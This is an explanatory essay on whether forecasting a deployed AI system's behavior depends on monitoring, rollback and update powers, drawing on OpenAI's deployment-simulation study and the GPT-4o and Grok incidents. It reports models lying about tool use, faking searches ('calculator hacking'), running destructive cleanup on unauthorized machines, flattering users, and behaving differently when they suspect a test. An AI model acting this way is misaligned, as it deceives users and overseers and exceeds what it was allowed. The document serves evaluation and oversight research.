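# Does predicting an AI system's future behavior require continued control over it?

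## What a forecast of AI behavior says, and what control after release includes

Before a company releases an AI model, evaluators test it to predict how it will behave after release. The company uses those predictions to decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what precautions. Governments and customers also rely on them. Users make predictions of their own, and *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) bases a user's trust in a model on their ability to predict what it will do with new inputs. People sometimes keep using a model for years after testing stops. During that time, the company may keep the power to monitor, change or withdraw the model, or it may have given that power up. How much a prediction depends on someone keeping that power is partly a technical question and partly a question about what the prediction is for.

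### Models, systems and ways of releasing them

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and afterwards anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. Hardly anyone uses the weights on their own. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, then defined a model as the trained weights plus the architecture that arranges them, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

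Operators usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. They may also add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or a working procedure, and guardrails, which are filters outside the model that block some inputs or outputs. None of these additions changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes them by training a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks, and the resulting model is called a derivative.

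The software around a model can greatly change its behavior, even when its weights stay the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt. Sun and colleagues recount how a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application, of producing obscene material. The court found the application at fault and cleared the underlying model, because the components around the model had drawn out the behavior.

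Users can reach a hosted model only through a provider's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their data and code and no restrictions on use. At one of the middle levels, customers can fine-tune a model through the provider's service without receiving the weights.

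A pre-release evaluation is a set of tests that someone runs on an AI system before its release. The tests may be exam questions, attempts to provoke bad behavior, or simulated jobs. Developers run most of them, but so do some governments and deployers, the firms that build products on a model. The UK AI Security Institute has tested several companies' models before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank puts its customer-service agents through simulated conversations, 100 at a time in under ten minutes, before real customers use them. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

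### Monitoring, rollback and update authority

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. The developer has full control in this sense before release. After release, it helps to consider three powers separately. Monitoring is seeing how people use the model and what it does. Rollback is withdrawing the model or restoring an earlier version. Update authority is the power to change the model or its instructions.

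Forecasting an AI system's behavior and controlling it are separate abilities in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The evaluators had no control over the model, and only OpenAI could reverse the update. Italy's data protection authority had a different kind of control in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT from operating in the country over the handling of personal data. The authority could stop the service but could not remove the data from the model's weights, and Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained there, unaffected by the remedies, when the service resumed.

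| Party | Monitoring | Rollback | Update authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Yes, through its own logs | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Little beyond download counts and public reports | Can end its own downloads, cannot recall copies | Can publish a fix, cannot make anyone install it |
| Deployer renting a hosted model | Its own customers' use | Can withdraw its own product | Its own prompt, tools and filters |
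| Person who downloads the weights | Their own copy | Their own copy | Their own copy, weights included |
| Government | Where the law lets it demand records | Can order a service within its reach to stop | Seldom directly |
| Outside evaluator | Usually only what the public sees | None | None |

The last row matters because an evaluator often loses access to the system when the test ends, and may then have no way to keep its forecast accurate or even to find out whether it was accurate.

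Releasing a model's weights redistributes these powers more than it eliminates them. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month and which the company has no reliable way to take back. OpenAI can still slow the model's spread. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends halting downloads of a harmful model and offering a safer replacement. But everyone who already has a copy holds all three powers over it.

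### Rates, ceilings and conditions

People use the word "forecast" for claims of quite different shapes, and some of them lean on control much harder than others.

A rate forecast predicts how often a behavior will occur in use, such as "Fewer than five conversations in every 100,000 will contain a false claim about having used a tool." It estimates *r*(*S*, *D*), the share of inputs drawn from real use *D* on which the system *S* shows the behavior. The rate can change if either the system or its users change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made forecasts of this type for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and later compared them with real use.

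A ceiling forecast predicts the most that a model could be made to do with a stated amount of effort. An example is "No team of five engineers with three months and $100,000 could get this model to take over a hospital's network unaided." *C*(*S*, *E*) is the best result that anyone could get from a system *S* with effort of at most *E*. An evaluator can try only some of the possible methods, and the best result among them cannot exceed *C*. A success therefore shows that the system has the ability, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is now commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability. Evaluators still make ceiling forecasts because decisions require them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a priority testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining,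 before anyone publishes a model's weights.

A conditional forecast applies only while its stated conditions hold. An example is "As long as the weights stay as tested and the output filter stays on, the model will refuse at least 99% of requests for working malware." This is a rate forecast, but a ceiling forecast can also have conditions. If someone switches the filter off, the forecast stops applying rather than being proved wrong, and people can no longer rely on it.

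### Three things "valid" can mean

The forecast about false claims of tool use is true if the share of conversations containing them stays under five in 100,000, whether or not anyone counts them. Someone can check it if they have a fair sample of the conversations and a reliable way to recognize the false claims. Whether the forecast is good enough to act on depends on the decision. An error by a factor of three hardly matters for false claims about using a calculator, but it could matter very much for advice about drug doses. The acceptable error is even smaller when nobody can undo the release.

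A forecast can satisfy one of these senses without satisfying the others. As Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds, and a well-founded probabilistic forecast can precede an unlikely outcome. Murphy (1993) made a similar set of distinctions for weather forecasts in *What is a good forecast?*, separating a forecast's consistency (its match with the forecaster's own judgment), its quality (its match with what happened) and its value (the benefit to people who make decisions with it). Quality is close to truth here, and value is close to being good enough to act on. Murphy doesn't list checkability, presumably because anyone can observe the weather. The public can't observe a chatbot's conversations with all its users in the same way. The provider has those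 records when it hosts the model, but when the model runs on private machines, no single party has them all.

### Testing the forecaster before release

Some checking of a forecast can happen before release, with no control over the model afterwards. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written for the research organization GovAI, Alan Chan proposes testing the forecaster along with the model. The forecaster, such as the developer's testing team, receives the results of one set of evaluations and predicts the results of a second set that it has not run. A judge then grades the predictions. Chan reasons that a team that cannot predict how its model will do on further tests probably cannot predict how the model will behave in the world either.

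Chan considers a regulator that licenses high-risk models. The regulator builds new tests of the same general kind as the developer's own, but with more varied inputs. It puts the developer in a monitored room with no way to run the tests, describes each one, and asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no. If the developer scores near 50%, it is guessing, and the regulator might ask for more evaluations, attach stricter monitoring to the release, or block the release for now.

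Chan acknowledges that running more tests and skipping the predictions might work just as well. Chan also notes that developers will learn to overestimate a model's abilities if the regulator penalizes underestimates most heavily, and so suggests grading the reasoning as well as the prediction.

Evan Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, warned that skill at predicting cases one can test may not carry over to the cases that matter, such as a model that deceives its testers. He added that such prediction may require no understanding, since a forecaster could train a similar model and watch what it does. Later work supports at least the second point. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's scores from a few of its known scores and the records of older models. It relies on regularities across models and does not explain why the new one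 behaves as it does. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the median error was 7.3 points with one known score and 2.4 with ten, which is accurate enough to be useful. The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, once proposed a related test. He no longer thinks passing it is sufficient, though he would keep it as one tool among several.

Chan also states a limit of prediction evaluations in a footnote. Predicting real behavior requires knowing which conditions the model will meet and how it will behave in them, but the evaluations measure only the second. A developer could pass every one of them and still not know what people will do with the model.

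### The argument that prediction requires control

The case for continued control starts from that gap. In numbered form it runs:

1. A test supports predictions only about the tested system in conditions like those of the test.
2. After release, the system and its conditions change.
3. Only someone with continued control can limit those changes, or notice them and correct the forecast.
4. So a valid forecast requires continued control.

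Ordinary statistics supports Premise 1. Barnett and Thiergart observe that if a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, it should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks are not drawn from a standard set. Nubank's simulations, for example, replace any tool that changes records with a stand-in, so they don't test for delays, lasting changes or side effects in the bank's real systems. The main objection is that knowing why a model succeeds can make it possible to forecast its behavior beyond the tested conditions. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes ability profiles that predict success on individual new tasks, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives tight bounds on untested behavior from observed behavior and the assumption that the agent is competent.

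In support of premise 2, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists the usual sources of change: inputs drift, users adapt to the system's behavior, and unplanned uses emerge. But weights do not change by themselves, so a downloaded copy that its owner leaves alone may change less than a hosted model that its provider keeps improving.

The GPT-4o episode casts doubt on premise 3 because people with no control over the model noticed the change. Open weights also cast doubt on it, because anyone with a copy can rerun the original tests.

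Even if all three premises hold, whether step 4 follows depends on what "valid" means. If it means true, the step does not follow, because a stranger could download a model, leave it unmodified and use it just as the evaluators expected. Their forecast would then be true even though nobody was monitoring the model. If "valid" means checkable, someone has to monitor a fair sample of use, but nobody needs the power to roll back or update the model. The argument is strongest if "valid" means accurate enough to base a decision on, because being able to withdraw a model changes how much error the decision can tolerate. It also depends on the type of forecast. A ceiling forecast already accounts for every modification within the stated effort, so it can hold even if nobody prevents them.

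### Two identical copies

Suppose a developer finishes and tests a model, then makes two copies. The developer runs one on its own servers with a system prompt, a guardrail and logging, and a stranger downloads the other. The copies have identical weights and test results. Which predictions about their behavior should differ?

Some forecasts should be the same for the hosted and downloaded copies of a model. Given the same prompt, software and settings, the two copies assign the same probabilities to every possible reply, regardless of who owns the machine. A forecast that assumes "unchanged weights, this system prompt, no filter" is therefore equally good for both. The developer can promise to keep those conditions in place for the hosted copy, but it has no control over them for the downloaded one.

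Rate forecasts for the two copies quickly diverge. The hosted copy serves many users, much like those who used the developer's last model, so past logs are a fair guide to what they will ask. The downloaded copy's use depends on what the stranger wants to do with it. But the forecasts differ because of what the forecaster knows about each copy's use, and sometimes the forecaster knows more about the downloaded copy. If the stranger wants only to sort old family letters and says so truthfully, the forecast for that copy may well be more precise.

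For equal effort, the ceiling on the downloaded copy is at least as high as on the hosted one, although the files are identical. Users of the hosted copy can try clever prompts, but the developer can cut them off. The stranger with the downloaded copy can try the same prompts without interference, and can also remove the guardrail and fine-tune the weights. Better methods invented years later could also raise the downloaded copy's ceiling, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% illustrates. The developer can retire the hosted copy before those methods arrive.

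Six months later, the developer has rewritten the system prompt twice and fine-tuned the hosted copy on new data, while the stranger has changed nothing. The original test results now describe the stranger's copy better than the developer's. However, the developer can track what its own copy has been doing and issue a new forecast, and only the stranger can do that for the other copy.

A hospital that downloads a model can freeze its weights, log every exchange and require new tests before anyone changes the prompt. It can then forecast how the model will behave under those conditions and maintain the conditions itself. A clinic that rents access to the hosted copy has to rely on the developer's assurance that the model hasn't changed since the clinic tested it.

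## Forecasts checked by a developer that still runs the model

Premise 3 is that keeping a forecast right takes continued control. If this holds anywhere, it should hold for a developer that hosts its own model. OpenAI came close to testing the premise with its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues describe the attempt, including its failures, in enough detail to work out which of OpenAI's powers the forecasts depended on.

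### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people have already had with an older model. It has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the model now in service. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in software that resembles the real service as closely as possible.
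3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each one, and count. The share of replies that the grader marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose someone asked the older model for the population of Peru and then for the average of three prices. The simulation keeps both questions and the older model's answer about Peru, and the new model answers only the question about prices. If the new model opens its web browser just to calculate the average, while behaving as though it had run a search, the grader records "calculator hacking". This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1.

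The method estimates the rate *r*(*S*, *D*), where *S* is the new system and *D* is a set of inputs from the old system's users. Williams and colleagues write *X* → *Y* for model *X* answering prompts that people gave to model *Y*, so their forecast for GPT-5.4 is *r*(5.4 → 5.2). (There was no GPT-5.3 model of the same type.) The method largely meets premise 1, because the test conditions are a sample of real, though slightly old, use. It leaves out how users react to the new model, since each simulation stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

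The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to be working in the background. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the conversations, and for these nine it also reads GPT-5.4's written reasoning.

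OpenAI's sample leaves out people who had not agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic OpenAI hosts for other companies' products. The forecasts therefore apply best to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the study provides little evidence about the rest.

### How close the forecasts came

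Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the second, they assumed that each kind of misbehavior would be as common as it had been with the previous model.

The simulation predicted the direction of change better than the older tests did. Over three releases, harmful-content rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test prompts, so the tests showed no change and the scoring counted this as a miss. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, and the researchers analyzed the other releases after the fact. The gap narrows when small changes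 are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

The forecasts of exact rates were often close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also get a high correlation.

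Assuming no change turned out to be a much tougher rival. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
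| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. It did worst on calculator hacking, where it forecast a steep fall but the rate tripled, making the forecast too low by a factor of 21. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

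To compare the methods overall, the researchers scored each forecast rate *p* against the *K* bad replies they found among *N*:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true rate. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average was no better (*p* = 0.66; a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence of a difference). Common behaviors affect this average most. The simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These differences almost cancel, and its result on calculator hacking makes its average worse than the no-change forecast's.

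The simulation was more accurate than last month's figures for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is an advantage because developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't use the simulation for those and last month's figures for the rest. Last month's figures also come from monitoring, so someone who has never seen the previous model in use can't even forecast that its rates will stay the same.

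### Which forecasts came before the release

OpenAI published a first set of forecasts on March 5, 2026, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model. For example, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The researchers later counted 63, although OpenAI had expected fewer than 47 because other safeguards would also be running. The forecast and the count may come from slightly different grading procedures.

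The team registered its forecasts and planned statistical tests in a public archive on March 6. Williams and colleagues say this was before the model's release, but the system card's date and the measurement window, which opened on March 12, seven days after deployment, both suggest the model came out on March 5. This discrepancy hardly matters, because nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes yet.

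After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21. The forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking belongs to this later set, so the researchers made it after the model was in use but before they knew the outcome.

The researchers then found and corrected two mistakes that had favored the simulation. They had miscalculated the forecasts from the older tests, which made those tests look worse than they were. They had also recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

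The simulation's advantage over the older tests could easily have been chance with the March forecasts (*p* = 0.13), looked strong with the April forecasts (*p* = 0.006), and was borderline after the corrections (*p* = 0.047). The simulation did not significantly beat the assumption of no change at any stage. Williams and colleagues say that their final comparison is not confirmatory, because they corrected its inputs after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three versions. The study contains no forecast set from before the release that clearly beat either the older tests or the assumption of no change.

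### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real service. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by running a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own users. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

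The first bracket measures the effect of changed usage, since the model and the simulation stay the same and only the conversations differ. The second measures how unfaithful the simulation is, since the conversations come from the same users and only the surroundings differ. The two can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast may contain two errors in opposite directions.

The unfaithful simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

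This weakens premise 2 a little, at least over short periods. Between releases, changes in what people asked for caused less forecast error than flaws in the test itself. But the models were closely related and served the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a model gains new abilities or tools. Rates also varied while a single model was in service, partly because OpenAI was adjusting the service.

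Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and online services as they work, and running an untested model on the real ones could cause the harm that the researchers want to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to simulate the responses of those files and services. At first, a judge model picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model a copy of the original code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

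For later releases, OpenAI used the method to forecast how its models would behave when its own staff used them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of staff coding work suggested GPT-5.6 Sol would overstep its instructions in serious ways more often than GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of staff use then found increases of similar size. In one case, a user authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others.

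The same card also reports that OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, but then changed its simulation so much that it could no longer check them fairly against what happened. It still had the forecasts and the conversations, but no longer had a common way of measuring both. To check its forecasts, a developer therefore needs to keep the original measuring procedure as well as the logs.

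### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A forecast from test behavior is worth little if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends. Replayed conversations should help, since real people wrote them for their own reasons.

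Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copies labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Most signs of a test were obvious, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations mislabeled as tests, people were trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

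A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment test. They found them in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of cases in a group of traditional tests that look for scheming. A reply under the forum summary by Williams and colleagues suggests that the simulated figure is lower than the real one because a simulation that doesn't imitate tools has fewer tool errors and other surprises, which tend to make a model suspect a test.

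The match may not last if newer models suspect tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated coding work at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but several models had produced that work, so the comparison is rough. In some 54,000 simulated tasks, Astra had 34 serious violations and Sol had 73. Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test. But when OpenAI looked only at the tasks where neither model had shown signs of test awareness, Astra had 57% fewer violations than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. That is somewhat reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

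### What private logs add

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to OpenAI's models of the time in return for letting the collectors publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with 100,000 of these conversations to see how much worse the forecasts would be.

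The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection a couple of years old. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the public data worked surprisingly well, though private logs helped. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average WildChat error for deception and similar behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance.

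These averages hide a serious weakness in predicting misbehavior that involves tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at a slightly larger set of models and separated out the six kinds of misbehavior most related to these. WildChat's errors on those six were about 37 times as large as on the rest. This may be because many of the conversations are so simple. About two thirds of the sample contained no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user just said hello. Even so, replaying WildChat brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

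Anyone could do the same for an open-weight model, without permission or control over other people's copies. They would get a conditional forecast: if people use this model roughly as WildChat's volunteers used ChatGPT, misbehavior will occur at about this rate. They could not find out how wrong the forecast was. Sheahan and Carroll could compare WildChat forecasts with the actual rates only because OpenAI had those rates in its logs. From an error factor of 2.44 for ChatGPT, a publisher of weights can infer very little about how far off the same method would be for a model that runs on private machines, perhaps for quite different purposes.

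### Behavior too rare to sample

Simulation also has trouble with rare events. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For the worst kinds of failure, that rate could still be far too high to ignore.

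Looking for new kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. With about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers calculated that they should catch any new kind that occurred in at least 2.86 of every 100,000 replies. Misbehavior that common would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears ten or more times. The audit found no new kinds in GPT-5.4. Only one case shows that it can detect new kinds of misbehavior. It would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1, before that model came out.

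One way to estimate how often rarer events occur is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues propose this for future versions and cite four papers from 2025 and 2026, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues, and *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues.

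Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about mixing household chemicals, and a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 of those. The rate of such answers across all conversations is one in ten million. A simulation of 100,000 chemical conversations would produce about ten dangerous answers, enough for a rough estimate of the rate in those conversations. Dividing that rate by 1,000 gives the rate for all use.

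But the division depends on knowing how often people bring up household chemicals. If a video triples the subject's share of conversations, the overall rate of dangerous answers about it triples too, even though the model hasn't changed. A host can find the new share in its logs and recalculate the rate. A publisher of weights can still say how the model handles a question about bleach, but not how many dangerous answers people are getting. How the model handles the question may be more useful to a parent or a poison center. Heavier sampling also doesn't help with failures in areas nobody thought to check.

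### An alarm at three cases

The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To see how much monitoring OpenAI would have needed to discover this, suppose it grades 20,000 randomly chosen replies after release. It would expect to find 0.34 cases at the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and about 7 at the true rate of 35.2.

When each reply has a small, independent chance of being a case, the number of cases roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly *k* cases is e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!. Suppose OpenAI decides in advance to treat three or more cases as an alarm. The probability of an alarm is one minus the probabilities of seeing zero, one or two:

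- If the forecast is right (λ = 0.34), 1 − e^(−0.34)(1 + 0.34 + 0.34²/2) ≈ 0.005.
- If the true rate is 35.2 per 100,000 (λ = 7.04), 1 − e^(−7.04)(1 + 7.04 + 7.04²/2) ≈ 0.97.

With 20,000 replies, a correct forecast would set off the alarm about once in 200 tries, while an error as large as the real one would set it off 97% of the time. That sample is small compared with the researchers' 700,000 conversations. With only 5,000 replies, the alarm would catch the error about a quarter of the time.

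The alarm shows that the forecast is too low, but not what the true rate is. If calculator hacking had stayed at the previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000, three or more cases would have turned up 38% of the time. A developer that ran 20 such alarms, one for each behavior, would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm even if all its forecasts were right. It would want to grade a second sample before doing anything drastic.

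All of this depends on the grader. If it sometimes mislabels honest replies as calculator hacking, the damage is limited, because the forecast and the later count include the same errors. It is more worrying if the grader misses real cases both before and after release, because the two figures would then agree and the forecast would look accurate despite omitting those cases. This risk is greatest for deception, because the grader relies on the model's reasoning to detect it, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models.

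A publisher of weights can't set this alarm because it never sees the replies. It may hear complaints, but seven complaints about calculator hacking could come from 20,000 replies or from 20 million. The publisher can't work out the number from download counts, because one copy may sit unused while another serves a whole company. Some users might agree to share their logs, which would be useful, but they probably use the model differently from people who would never share theirs. A company that downloads the model could set the alarm for its own copy, but it would learn only about its own use.

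### Monitoring did the work

Of the three powers, OpenAI's forecasts relied on monitoring. The researchers took their prompts from records of how people used GPT-5.2, then used records of how they used GPT-5.4 to find the errors and their sources. Rollback played no part, because the researchers would have found the same 35.2 cases per 100,000 even if OpenAI had lost the ability to withdraw GPT-5.4 when the measurements began.

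OpenAI's power to update the model did not make the forecasts true or checkable either. It would have let OpenAI respond to calculator hacking after counting the cases, which matters to users but is separate from predicting it. OpenAI could also improve its simulation after the release, but that meant changing its test software, which did not require the power to change the released model.

Premise 3 therefore holds here only as a claim about monitoring, which the developer doesn't have to do itself. An outside auditor could carry out all five steps without being able to change or withdraw anything, if it had the graders, early access to the model, and a random sample of conversations with personal details removed.

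## When the developer's own updates make a forecast wrong

OpenAI's power to update GPT-5.4 did not help it predict the model's behavior. Updating a model can make a prediction worse, because each update replaces part of the system that the evaluators tested. If the model keeps its name, people may keep applying the old figure to a system it no longer describes. Premise 3 relies on the developer to limit changes after release, but the developer of a hosted model makes many of those changes itself.

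### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT-4o update it withdrew. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account published on May 2, 2025, covers the training, the tests and the withdrawal.

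Since launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. Each update's training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

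The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

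The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ones, so a model that had learned to please people would probably pass. If OpenAI had forecast that users would like the update, the test would have supported the forecast and still missed the problem.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

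OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and its release notes gave few details about what had changed. An outside evaluator who had tested GPT-4o in March therefore had no warning that the results might no longer apply. The company has since promised to announce even subtle changes, to test for sycophancy, and to let behavioral problems block a launch. OpenAI introduced the fault by updating the model, but its ability to make updates also let it partly fix the fault on Sunday night, well before the rollback was complete.

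### Changed instructions in Grok

A developer can change a hosted model's behavior just as abruptly without retraining it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on who could change them, and have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

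Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had deliberately changed Grok's instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). But xAI blamed a later, accidental change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update to other code on the night of July 7 had brought back retired instructions, which were active for 16 hours.

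To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the behavior changed, and identified three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The instruction to match the tone carried an obvious risk that Grok would respond to a thread full of hate speech with more of it.

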